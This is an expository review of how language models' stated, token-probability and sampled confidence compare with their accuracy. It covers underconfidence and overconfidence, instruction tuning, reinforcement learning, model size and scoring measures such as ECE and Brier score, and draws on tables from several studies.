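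Even at high accuracy, underconfidence varies from model to model. On SAT-EN, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash all got 98.8% of the questions right, but they were underconfident by 16, 6 and 10 points respectively. At that accuracy they had little room to be overconfident, but they could have been less underconfident than they were.

### Controlling for difficulty

Comparing models with the same accuracy on the same questions removes the most obvious effect of difficulty. On the logic puzzles, o3 and both Gemini models got 96.5% right. The Gemini models were overconfident by 1 to 1.5 points and o3 was underconfident by 15, so the difference must come from their confidence. Few models match this closely. An evaluator who picks tests on which two models happened to score alike may be selecting one model's lucky results and the other's unlucky ones.

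An evaluator can also report the signed error separately for easy, medium and hard questions. This needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the answers being scored, so that the same accuracy isn't used twice. Juslin and colleagues split the questions in each data set in half, measured difficulty on one half and the signed error on the other, and then swapped the halves.

An evaluator can estimate the difficulty of individual questions from the error rates of other models. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines a problem's difficulty as the share of models in a reference group of eight that got it wrong, excluding the model under test. This measure agreed only moderately with human difficulty ratings, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.54 on two sets of mathematics problems. The moderate agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because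 a problem that is hard for people may be easy for models.

Bao and colleagues also examined which signals from a model track this difficulty. How often the model's answer changed when they reworded the problem correlated with difficulty at 0.53 and 0.56, while its average uncertainty about the next token correlated at only 0.24 and 0.26. A confidence score based on next-token uncertainty would probably respond too little to difficulty, although a correlation alone doesn't show whether a score is calibrated.

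A model's own ratings are a less reliable way to sort test questions by difficulty. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, models could recognise the very hardest tasks, but their ratings of the rest barely tracked how often they succeeded.

Tasks with known probabilities, such as LifeEval, offer the most control, but they cover a narrow range of subjects and a model may have memorised the answers. An evaluator could invent new tasks, for example by describing an urn of coloured balls and asking for the chance that a guess about the next draw is right. But the model could calculate that chance from the description, so its confidence would depend more on arithmetic than on knowing the limits of its knowledge.

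## How the source of confidence and post-training change the sign

A model can be underconfident by one measure of confidence and overconfident by another, even on the same answers. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) report results in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that show this for Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model. They gave it questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, and took the option with the highest probability as its answer. They then showed the model the question and that answer, and asked for the probability that the answer was correct.

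The instruction-tuned version got 82.5% of the questions right. Its mean stated confidence was 39.0%, so by that measure it was underconfident by 43.5 points.

The model's token probabilities were overconfident. Proskurina and colleagues don't report its mean confidence, but a lower bound can be calculated from the average entropy they do report. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the options, and in bits it is at least twice the probability outside the top option. The reported average is 7.6% of the maximum for five options, or 0.176 bits, so on average at most 8.8% of the probability fell outside the top option. Mean confidence was therefore at least 91.2%, which is at least 8.7 points above the model's accuracy.

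The base version, trained only to predict text, got 85.2% right. Its token-probability ECE was 1.6 points, so its mean token-probability confidence was within 1.6 points of its accuracy, but its mean stated confidence was 27.4%.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 models on eight classification tasks. The average correlation between the two across questions was only 0.135, so a model's stated confidence reveals little about its token probabilities.

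### What pushes each kind of confidence up or down

Token probabilities tend to be too low for answers longer than an option letter. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 35% of the time and a full sentence naming Paris 20% of the time. It is right 95% of the time, but no single wording has a probability above 40%. Length also lowers the probability of an answer, which is the product of its token probabilities, so twenty tokens at 95% each give 36%. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* tested a version of this product that partly allows for differences in wording, and on long scientific answers it still fell towards zero whether or not the answer was right.

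Stated confidence depends on which numbers a model tends to use. If a model only ever states 80%, 90% or 100%, its average confidence can match an accuracy of 97% on a uniformly easy test only if it mixes those values in the right proportions. Zhang and colleagues asked for a score from 0 to 10 and found that smaller base models mostly gave scores around 8 or 10. Adding criticism or approval to the prompt could raise the scores without bringing them closer to the token probabilities.

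When a model gives its confidence in words, the way researchers convert those words into numbers can also change the sign. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", spaced equally from 0 to 1, so "high" became 83% and "very high" became 100%. A model that is right on 95% of its answers in both categories would look underconfident by 12 points when it answers "high" and overconfident by 5 points when it answers "very high".

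A model can look decisive and still give too low a probability to "this answer is true". *Know When You're Wrong* reports that Qwen3-4B's confidence dropped towards 0 where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly 1 once accuracy passed a certain level. If a model gives each answer in a group a 2% chance of being true and 20% of them are right, it is underconfident on that group by 18 percentage points.

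Sampled confidence is biased upward when the same few replies are used both to choose the answer and to measure its share. Measuring the share in fresh replies can bias it downward. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. The majority answer among five replies has an average share of 70% in those five but only 54% in fresh ones. The second figure is below 60% because the majority answer is sometimes the one the model gives less often. Wang and colleagues prove that both figures approach 60% as the number of replies grows, and that they differ mainly on questions where the top two answers are close. With five replies, using the same replies instead of fresh ones raises confidence by about 17 points in this example, which is enough to change the sign of a small error.

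### Whose answer it is

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own. They used small and large versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They placed each option either in the model's own reply or in the user's message, then measured the model's confidence that it was correct. They later repeated the experiment on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, and on MMLU with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

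| Source of confidence | Open models, MMLU | Open models, GSM8K | GPT-5.2, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +15.8 points | +19.5 points | +7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | +18.1 points | +10.1 points | +11.2 points |
| Words | +26.8 points | +13.5 points | +22.2 points |

On average, models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. On MMLU, stated confidence rose by 1.5 percentage points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B. A tendency to defer to users would have produced the opposite result. The researchers' explanation is that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to believe it.

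The models were overconfident in both conditions. Exactly one option in four was correct, so their average confidence in an option should have been 25%. Depending on the source of confidence, it was about 50% to 79% for options presented as the model's own and 34% to 61% for those presented as the user's. These averages include wrong options that the model would never have chosen, so they don't measure the signed error on its actual answers.

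Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model for its confidence. This lowers confidence in right and wrong answers alike, so it corrects for overconfidence. It would probably increase the calibration error of a model like Qwen2.5-7B, whose stated confidence is already far too low.

### Base models before and after instruction tuning

Proskurina and colleagues give direct evidence of underconfidence in base models, because they report both accuracy and mean stated confidence. They compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on CommonsenseQA, MMLU and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The signed errors below, in percentage points, are calculated from their figures.

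| Model and test | Base accuracy | Base confidence | Base signed error | Tuned accuracy | Tuned confidence | Tuned signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.6 | 49.6 | −31.0 | 81.6 | 60.4 | −21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 71.8 | 59.8 | −12.0 | 71.7 | 68.7 | −3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 85.2 | 27.4 | −57.8 | 82.5 | 39.0 | −43.5 |
| Mistral-7B, ARC-Easy | 80.1 | 76.6 | −3.5 | 83.4 | 93.8 | +10.4 |
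| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 59.6 | 84.9 | +25.3 | 59.7 | 91.5 | +31.8 |
| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4 | 47.9 | −9.5 | 69.2 | 92.2 | +23.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2 | 49.2 | −33.0 | 82.2 | 90.4 | +8.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 64.1 | 48.2 | −15.9 | 68.4 | 91.8 | +23.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8 | 46.8 | −24.0 | 75.9 | 91.1 | +15.2 |

The base models were underconfident in eight of the nine comparisons. Instruction tuning raised stated confidence every time, and in five cases it turned underconfidence into overconfidence. Qwen remained underconfident on all three tests.

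Instruction tuning made token-probability ECE worse in all nine comparisons, but it lowered the ECE of stated confidence in six. On ARC-Easy, Llama's accuracy didn't change, but its stated confidence went from 33 points too low to about 8 points too high, so its ECE fell from 33.0 to 8.5 points. Tuning improved calibration here, contrary to the common finding that it does harm, because the base model's stated confidence was so far below its accuracy.

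However, a low stated probability from a base model may not mean much doubt. Base models haven't learned to answer requests for a probability, and the prompt included no examples. On MMLU, the Qwen base model had a net signed error of −12.0 points but an ECE of 40.8, which implies 26.4 points of underconfidence and 14.4 of overconfidence. Many of its stated probabilities were therefore also far too high. Zhang and colleagues showed their base models two worked examples with confidence scores. They report a lower average ECE for stated confidence in base models (0.191) than in instruction-tuned ones (0.287), the opposite of what Proskurina and colleagues mostly found. ECE is unsigned, so these averages don't show whether the base models were underconfident.

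*Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) gives another reason not to assume that every base model is underconfident. A model listed as qwen-7b-base had more than 95% confidence on cause-and-effect questions but answered only 32.8% correctly, so it was overconfident by more than 62 percentage points. The "base" label may be wrong, because the paper groups this model with the instruction-tuned models in its calibration plots.

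### When asking for a number reverses the pattern

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found a similar change of sign in token probabilities. They gave models ten facts about each of 160,000 people from a US census survey and asked whether the person earned more than $50,000. Their signed score uses the model's confidence in the outcome it gives the higher probability, so the forecasts are already folded.

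When the models answered A or B, the base version of Llama 3 70B was right 70% of the time and underconfident by 7 points, which implies a mean confidence of about 63%. The instruction-tuned version was right 69% of the time and overconfident by 22 points, with a mean confidence of about 91%. Tuning raised the model's mean confidence by nearly 30 points without making it more accurate.

Cruz and colleagues then asked the models for a numerical probability instead. The base models became more overconfident, while the average error of the instruction-tuned models moved close to zero. The base models in Proskurina and colleagues' study stated low confidence, but on a different task. Cruz and colleagues derived each answer from the model's stated probability of a high income, so folded confidence couldn't be below 50%. The Llama base model's accuracy fell to 54%, so it could have been underconfident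 by at most 4 points. In Proskurina and colleagues' study, the answer was already fixed, and the model could state any number down to zero.

### Why rewards sharpen probabilities

Base models learn by minimising log loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose that for a certain kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and B is right 30% of the time. If the model gives A a probability of *p*, its average log loss is:

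−0.7 ln(*p*) − 0.3 ln(1 − *p*)

The loss is lowest at *p* = 0.7, which is also the calibrated confidence. In reinforcement learning, the model instead produces an answer and gets a reward. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is:

0.7*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.4*p*

This is highest at *p* = 1, where the model always answers A, so training pushes its confidence towards 100% while its accuracy stays at 70%. *Know When You're Wrong* makes this argument for PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods. It reaches a similar conclusion for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two replies. Rewards that also score the model's stated confidence, like those Tan and colleagues studied, can avoid this overconfidence or push the error in a chosen direction.

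In the paper's results, Gemma 3 4B appears almost totally confident in its answers. A model that gives every answer 100% confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate. On the reading questions of BoolQ, Gemma's ECE was 15.4 points and its error rate was 16.1%. On HellaSwag, where models choose the best ending for a passage, its ECE was 35.7 points and its error rate was 36.9%. Underconfidence could also produce these ECEs, but they would then be unlikely to match the error rates so closely.

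*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* calls this concentration of probability "polarisation". It compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on four multiple-choice tests, using the probabilities they assigned to the option letters. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had already documented worse calibration after post-training, but it did not examine how the distribution of confidences had changed.

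Polarisation is different from overconfidence. A model whose confidence is always 99% is overconfident by 39 points if it is right 60% of the time, but calibrated if it is right 99% of the time. It can never be underconfident by more than 1 point, so polarised option-letter probabilities can be only slightly underconfident.

Training models to reason doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and had polarised probabilities, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options and kept their probabilities more spread out. The study suggests that training methods explain the difference, but the developers haven't published enough detail to test this.

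### Supervised tuning and calibration training

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers with the same log loss as pretraining, so in theory it should preserve calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* reports that supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning cut the average ECE of Qwen3-4B over seven tasks from 0.163 to 0.034. ECE has no sign, so this result can't show whether the fine-tuned model was slightly underconfident or overconfident.

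Huang and colleagues found that supervised tuning alone can cause overconfidence. They tuned Gemma2-2B on OpenHermes, a set of example instructions and replies, and tested it on a version of MMLU in 42 languages. Accuracy rose from 32.6% to 37.2%, but ECE rose from 0.051 to 0.317. Average entropy after tuning was 0.949 bits, so mean confidence was at least 52.6% and the model was overconfident by at least 15 points. Confidence also rose in languages missing from the tuning data. In Yoruba, it rose while accuracy stayed the same.

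The results most likely differ because of the choice of test questions. *Know When You're Wrong* tuned its model on the same seven tasks it used for testing, and log loss encourages calibration on questions like those in the training data. Huang and colleagues tested their models on questions quite different from their training data.

Label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than 100% probability for each correct token, prevented most of the damage. With a smoothing rate of 0.1, the tuned Gemma model had an ECE of 0.044 and almost the same accuracy. Neither the ECE nor the entropy is enough to tell whether smoothing made the model underconfident.

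### When the right answer wins by a small majority

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest systematic underconfidence in sampled agreement. The researchers measured confidence by sampling 50 replies to each question and grouping them by meaning. They ran more than 650 experiments on base and instruction-tuned models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of trivia questions.

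Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through log loss. If a model were right on only 60% of the questions where its main answer had a 70% share, it could reduce its loss by making that answer less likely. To do so, it must be able to tell from the question alone how often it will give each answer. This is plausible when the question is the capital of France, but much less so when it is a mathematics problem the model has to work through step by step.

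Base models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct. Instruction-tuned models that wrote out their reasoning were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct, which consists mainly of competition-level problems. This change of sign fits the hard-easy effect, though the two sets differ in more than difficulty. None of the settings was mostly underconfident on the trivia questions.

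The underconfidence comes from taking a vote. Suppose 60% of a model's attempts at a problem reach the right answer and the rest make different mistakes. With 50 attempts, the right answer almost always wins. If every problem is like this, the model's accuracy is close to 100% but its confidence, measured as the winning answer's share of the votes, is 60%, so it is underconfident by about 40 points. A single attempt would be right only 60% of the time, which matches the confidence. The winning answer's share of the votes therefore underestimates its chance of being right, at least on problems where the mistakes are scattered.

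To test their explanation, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of final answers directly from the question. Calibration error was highest where these predictions were poor, mostly when the models wrote out their reasoning. Among three related versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and the version with supervised tuning were better calibrated than the DPO version. Both comparisons use an unsigned error, so they support the explanation of when calibration fails but don't show whether the models were overconfident or underconfident.

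Among the underconfident settings, calibration error showed little relation to accuracy until accuracy approached 100%, when the error tended to shrink. Nakkiran and colleagues are unsure how robust this is. The correct answer could win every vote with barely more than half of the model's replies, so a model can be perfectly accurate and still underconfident.

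## What signed measures show across model families and sizes

When a paper reports a model's mean confidence and accuracy on the same answers, readers can calculate the net signed error, even if ECE is the only calibration measure the paper gives. These figures help test three claims: that larger models are better calibrated, that they tend more towards underconfidence, and that a model's family matters more than its size. A family is a group of models that a developer releases under one name, often in several sizes. Size is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, so a 7B model has 7 billion of them.

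Two models can have different signed errors because of their confidence, their accuracy or both:

change in signed error = change in mean confidence − change in accuracy

Rising accuracy on a fixed test is therefore enough to lower the signed error, so each of the three claims needs a check of how much of its result comes from rising accuracy.

### Signed errors from three studies

In *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of Llama 2 and tested them on two tasks. In the inference task, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the paraphrase task, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

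*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three recent models on tasks done by typing commands in a terminal, such as fixing software or processing data. Before each task, the model estimated its chance of success. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion parameters, as does Tmax-9B, a version of it with further training for terminal tasks. Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 has 744 billion. The tasks came from two sets, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1.

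In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra how likely it was to settle open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis.

| Model | Generation | Task | Source of confidence | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Net signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | Inference | Token probability | 84.9% | 85.5% | −0.6 |
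| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | Inference | Token probability | 83.2% | 88.3% | −5.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Inference | Token probability | 80.2% | 91.1% | −10.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | Inference | Stated | 99.0% | 85.5% | +13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | Inference | Stated | 98.7% | 88.3% | +10.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Inference | Stated | 89.8% | 91.1% | −1.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | Paraphrase | Token probability | 90.4% | 89.0% | +1.4 |
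| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | Paraphrase | Token probability | 90.7% | 89.1% | +1.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Paraphrase | Token probability | 92.1% | 92.3% | −0.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | Paraphrase | Stated | 99.0% | 89.0% | +10.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2023 | Paraphrase | Stated | 98.8% | 89.1% | +9.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2023 | Paraphrase | Stated | 93.8% | 92.3% | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | TBLite | Stated in advance | 80% | 42% | +38 |
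| Tmax-9B | 2026 | TBLite | Stated in advance | 77% | 55% | +22 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B) | 2026 | TBLite | Stated in advance | 86% | 73% | +13 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Stated in advance | 63% | 22% | +41 |
| Tmax-9B | 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Stated in advance | 56% | 32% | +24 |
| GLM-5.2 (744B) | 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Stated in advance | 77% | 62% | +15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra (size unpublished) | 2026 | Open conjectures | Stated in advance | 62% | 10% | +51 |

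Signed errors are directly comparable only between rows with the same task and the same source of confidence. In the last seven rows, confidence is measured before the model answers, so a positive error means the model overestimated its success rate. The mean predictions for the terminal tasks are the sum of the published overconfidence and the published success rate, and are accurate only to about one percentage point.

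None of these models belongs to the Claude 5, GPT-6 or Gemini 4 generation, so the newest models may have different signed errors.

### One family at three sizes

Rai and colleagues chose Llama 2 over newer families because Meta had trained the 7B, 13B and 70B versions separately on the same data. They found no consistent relationship between model size and ECE. With token-probability confidence, ECE on the inference task rose from 0.013 for the 7B model to 0.110 for the 70B model. On the paraphrase task, the 70B model had the lowest ECE, 0.005.

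The signed errors change more regularly with model size. The 70B model's signed error was lower than the 7B model's in all four comparisons, and in three of them it fell with each increase in size. The exception was token-probability confidence on paraphrases, where all three errors were within 2 points of zero.

The direction of the error still depended on the task. The 13B model's token probabilities were underconfident by 5.1 points on inference and overconfident by 1.6 points on paraphrases. The model's accuracy was almost the same on both tasks, so the hard-easy effect can't explain the reversal. It may be because the inference task has three labels and the paraphrase task has two, so confidence in the chosen label can't fall below 33% on inference or 50% on paraphrases.

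The source of confidence mattered just as much. On the inference task, the 13B model was underconfident when judged by its token probabilities but overconfident by 10.4 points when it stated a percentage. Its stated confidence varied little, with 99.6% of the values above 90%. All of the 7B model's values were above 90%, while the 70B model's varied more, with about half below 90%. The errors for stated confidence assume that asking for a percentage did not change the models' answers, because the paper gives only one accuracy for each model and task.

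Some of the smallest errors have no clear direction. On paraphrases, the 70B model's net signed error was −0.2 points, which is within the margin of error of roughly 0.3 points for about 40,000 test pairs, although Rai and colleagues describe all three models as overconfident on this task. The 7B model's −0.6 points on inference is also within its margin of about 0.7 points. The 70B model's 10.9 points of underconfidence are far outside the margin of error.

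### Predicting success before starting

Suvarna and colleagues showed each model only the description of a task and asked it to predict its probability of success. They averaged five such predictions and compared the result with the model's success rate over 32 attempts. For one task in Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

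On TBLite, the three models' mean predictions were all between 77% and 86%, but their actual success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. The models therefore differed in overconfidence mostly because some were better at the tasks than others.

The models' predictions tracked the change in difficulty between benchmarks fairly well. From TBLite to the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, Tmax-9B's success rate fell by 24 points and its mean prediction by about 22. For the other two models, the drop in mean prediction was also more than 80% of the drop in success rate. All three were overconfident on both benchmarks, and their overconfidence rose by only 2 or 3 points on the harder one, which could easily be chance with 100 tasks in one set and 89 in the other.

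The size of the overconfidence also depends on the harness, the software that runs a model's commands and returns the results. The request for a prediction did not specify which harness would be used. In a separate comparison of four harnesses on TBLite, GLM-5.2's success rate ranged from 73% to 84% and Qwen3.5-9B's from 25% to 43%. With the same mean predictions, GLM-5.2 would be overconfident by 2 to 13 points, depending on the harness, and Qwen3.5-9B by 37 to 55.

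The conjecture study found much greater overconfidence. In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They later removed 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model's probabilities implied that it would settle about 54 of the remaining 87, but it settled 9. Its proofs passed a computer check in the proof language Lean.

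The model was overconfident in all five bins, so its ECE of 0.513 equals its net signed error. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 5.5% to 18.5%, which puts the overconfidence between 43 and 56 percentage points. Its probabilities still carried some information, since it settled 3 of the 8 conjectures it rated between 80% and 89% but only 2 of the 42 it rated between 50% and 59%.

The request may have inflated these numbers. A model that would otherwise have rated only 30 of its candidates at 50% or higher would have had to overstate its chances on the other 70 to fill the list, and nearly half of the 87 ratings were just above the 50% minimum. The study also can't show how the model would rate problems it gives less than a 50% chance of solving. If it solves 15% of the problems it rates at 5%, it is underconfident on those, and its net error over all open problems could be much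 closer to zero. But leaving out the lower ratings doesn't by itself explain the overconfidence above 50%, because a calibrated model would still solve about 60% of the problems it rates at 60%.

### Are larger models better calibrated?

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest evidence across model families and sizes. It tested 80 models from 2025 and earlier, with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The researchers measured confidence in three ways: from token probabilities, from a number the model stated, and from hedging words such as "probably", which another model converted into a score.

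Larger models generally had lower ECE by all three measures. The clearest comparison was within the Qwen3 family, from 0.6B to 32B, because Alibaba trained those models in similar ways. The improvement levelled off as size increased, and the 8B model was competitive with larger ones.

But the study reports ECE without a sign, so it doesn't show whether the larger models became less overconfident by lowering their confidence or by getting more answers right. The second explanation is plausible because of how Tao and colleagues measured confidence. They used the typical probability of the tokens in a response, so a reply of twenty tokens at 95% each counts as 95% confidence. This measure can stay high even when the answer is wrong, and if it does, ECE falls automatically as accuracy rises. The researchers also excluded replies in the wrong format, which small models tend to produce more often,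 so the different sizes may not have been compared on quite the same questions.

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) reports both accuracy and ECE for stated confidence, so we can use its results to test this explanation. It doesn't report mean confidence, but mean confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE, and it equals that sum when no bin is underconfident. The table applies this limit to three sizes of Mistral model on SimpleQA (factual questions) and AIME (competition mathematics).

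| Model | Test | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | SimpleQA | 10.9% | 82.6 | 93.5% |
| Mistral Medium | SimpleQA | 20.2% | 68.8 | 89.0% |
| Mistral Large | SimpleQA | 28.7% | 64.2 | 92.9% |
| Mistral Small | AIME | 5.0% | 62.5 | 67.5% |
| Mistral Medium | AIME | 30.0% | 54.8 | 84.8% |
| Mistral Large | AIME | 43.3% | 44.0 | 87.3% |

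Accuracy on SimpleQA was so low that the models were probably overconfident in nearly every bin, so their mean confidence was probably close to its upper limit, which is accuracy plus ECE. From Mistral Small to Mistral Large, accuracy rose by 17.8 points and ECE fell by 18.4, so this limit hardly moved. Mistral Large looks better calibrated because it answered more questions correctly. On AIME, accuracy rose by 38.3 points but ECE fell by only 18.5, which suggests that the larger models were also more confident.

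On MedQA's medical exam questions, the larger Mistral model was neither more accurate nor noticeably better calibrated. Mistral Large answered 75.3% correctly and Mistral Small 80.0%, and their ECEs were almost the same, at 11.1 and 11.4 points.

Rising accuracy can also make calibration worse. Suppose four models of increasing size all state 90% confidence and get 60%, 80%, 90% and 98% of a test's questions right. Their ECEs are 0.30, 0.10, 0 and 0.08. ECE falls with size until accuracy matches confidence, then rises as accuracy exceeds it. On a hard exam such as MMLU-Pro, most models' accuracy is still below their confidence, so ECE falls as accuracy rises. On the inference task, the 7B Llama 2 model's accuracy already matched the confidence measured from its token probabilities, so ECE rose with size.

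Larger models also did not consistently have lower ECE among the older networks that Rai and colleagues tested, and some had higher ECE than smaller ones. In the BERT family of text classifiers, the smallest version's ECE was 68% lower than the standard version's on the inference task. Among three image classifiers, the largest was the worst calibrated and the middle one the best.

#### Scores that reward accuracy

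The choice of score can also make large models look better calibrated. In ConfidenceBench, ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, three times each. They report that the larger model of each generation always had the better Brier score. Most developers don't publish model sizes, so "larger" here means the more expensive tier. The table compares these pairs, with the larger model's figure first.

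| Models | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% / 69.0% | 0.103 / 0.145 | 0.069 / 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 / Sonnet 4.5 | 74.5% / 70.8% | 0.149 / 0.183 | 0.141 / 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 / Sonnet 4 | 67.3% / 57.8% | 0.191 / 0.251 | 0.124 / 0.169 |
| GPT-5 / GPT-5 Mini | 76.6% / 72.1% | 0.117 / 0.131 | 0.067 / 0.091 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3.1 Flash-Lite | 82.7% / 55.3% | 0.103 / 0.367 | 0.086 / 0.344 |
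| Gemini 2.5 Pro / 2.5 Flash | 69.4% / 60.6% | 0.213 / 0.227 | 0.198 / 0.188 |

The larger model had the better Brier score in all six comparisons but the better ECE in only four. In the other two, the difference for Gemini 2.5 was within the variation between runs, but Claude Opus 4.5 was clearly worse calibrated than Sonnet 4.5.

The two scores disagree because the Brier score also depends on accuracy. A perfectly calibrated model that gives every answer 60% confidence has a Brier score of 0.24, and one that gives every answer 90% has a score of 0.09. The larger model was more accurate in every pair, which gave it an advantage on the Brier score apart from any difference in calibration.

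The Behavioral Alignment Score has the same property. Wu and colleagues propose it as a measure of how useful a model's confidence is for deciding when to answer. A right answer with confidence *s* scores *s*, and a wrong one scores *s* + ln(1 − *s*), which is a large negative number when the model was nearly certain. The two calibrated models would average 0.23 and 0.67. Wu and colleagues find that larger models tend to score higher, but part of that trend comes from their higher accuracy.

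Accuracy doesn't fully explain why some models' confidence is more reliable than others'. In the study of 80 models, the larger Qwen3 models were also better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, at least by token probability and stated confidence. Raising accuracy without changing confidence would not normally have this effect. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, in reasoning mode, was about 15 points less accurate than GPT-4.1 but had more reliable confidence by all three measures. Larger models tend to have lower ECE on hard tests, and their confidence may better reflect what they can and can't answer, but lower ECE alone is weak evidence of that.

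### Do larger models drift towards underconfidence?

The larger model has a lower signed error in every comparison of a small and a large model in the three studies. The next table lists the contributions of confidence and accuracy separately, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Task and source of confidence | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Change in signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
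| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Inference, token probability | −4.7 | +5.6 | −10.3 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Inference, stated | −9.2 | +5.6 | −14.8 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Paraphrase, token probability | +1.7 | +3.3 | −1.6 |
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Paraphrase, stated | −5.2 | +3.3 | −8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to GLM-5.2 | TBLite, stated in advance | +6 | +31 | −25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B to GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, stated in advance | +15 | +41 | −26 |

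On the terminal tasks, GLM-5.2 was more confident than Qwen3.5-9B. It was less overconfident only because it succeeded much more often. For Llama 2, higher accuracy accounts for all of the change in overconfidence in one comparison and between 38% and 55% of it in the other three. In those three, the 70B model also gave lower confidences than the 7B model.

This is some evidence of a real drift, but it comes from a single family, released in 2023, after fine-tuning on the same tasks used for testing. Rai and colleagues also used one learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) for all three models, which may not suit both the 7B and the 70B model. By contrast, in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's search for hidden miscalibration, the extra error in the worst region rose and fell irregularly with size.

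A model with a lower signed error can still be overconfident. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success by 13 points even on the easier tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a newer and more capable model than most of the others, overestimated its success by 51 points. Evaluators usually give the strongest models the hardest problems, where overconfidence can be large. If they replace a test whenever models get good at it, they will rarely see accuracy exceed confidence.

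Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was underconfident on all four types of question in ConfidenceBench: spatial puzzles, exact calculations, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. ffrench-Constant and colleagues show the signed errors only in a chart, but the model's ECE implies that its net underconfidence was at most 6.9 points. Its accuracy was 76%, so its mean confidence was between 69% and 76%.

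The underconfidence on the last type of question, which other strong models shared, may partly come from the prompt. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess among the four options, and the models often gave exactly that number on these questions. They were right far more than a quarter of the time, presumably because some options were more plausible than others. A model that follows the prompt's definition will look underconfident whenever its guesses are better than random. The prompt can't as easily explain the underconfidence on the other three types.

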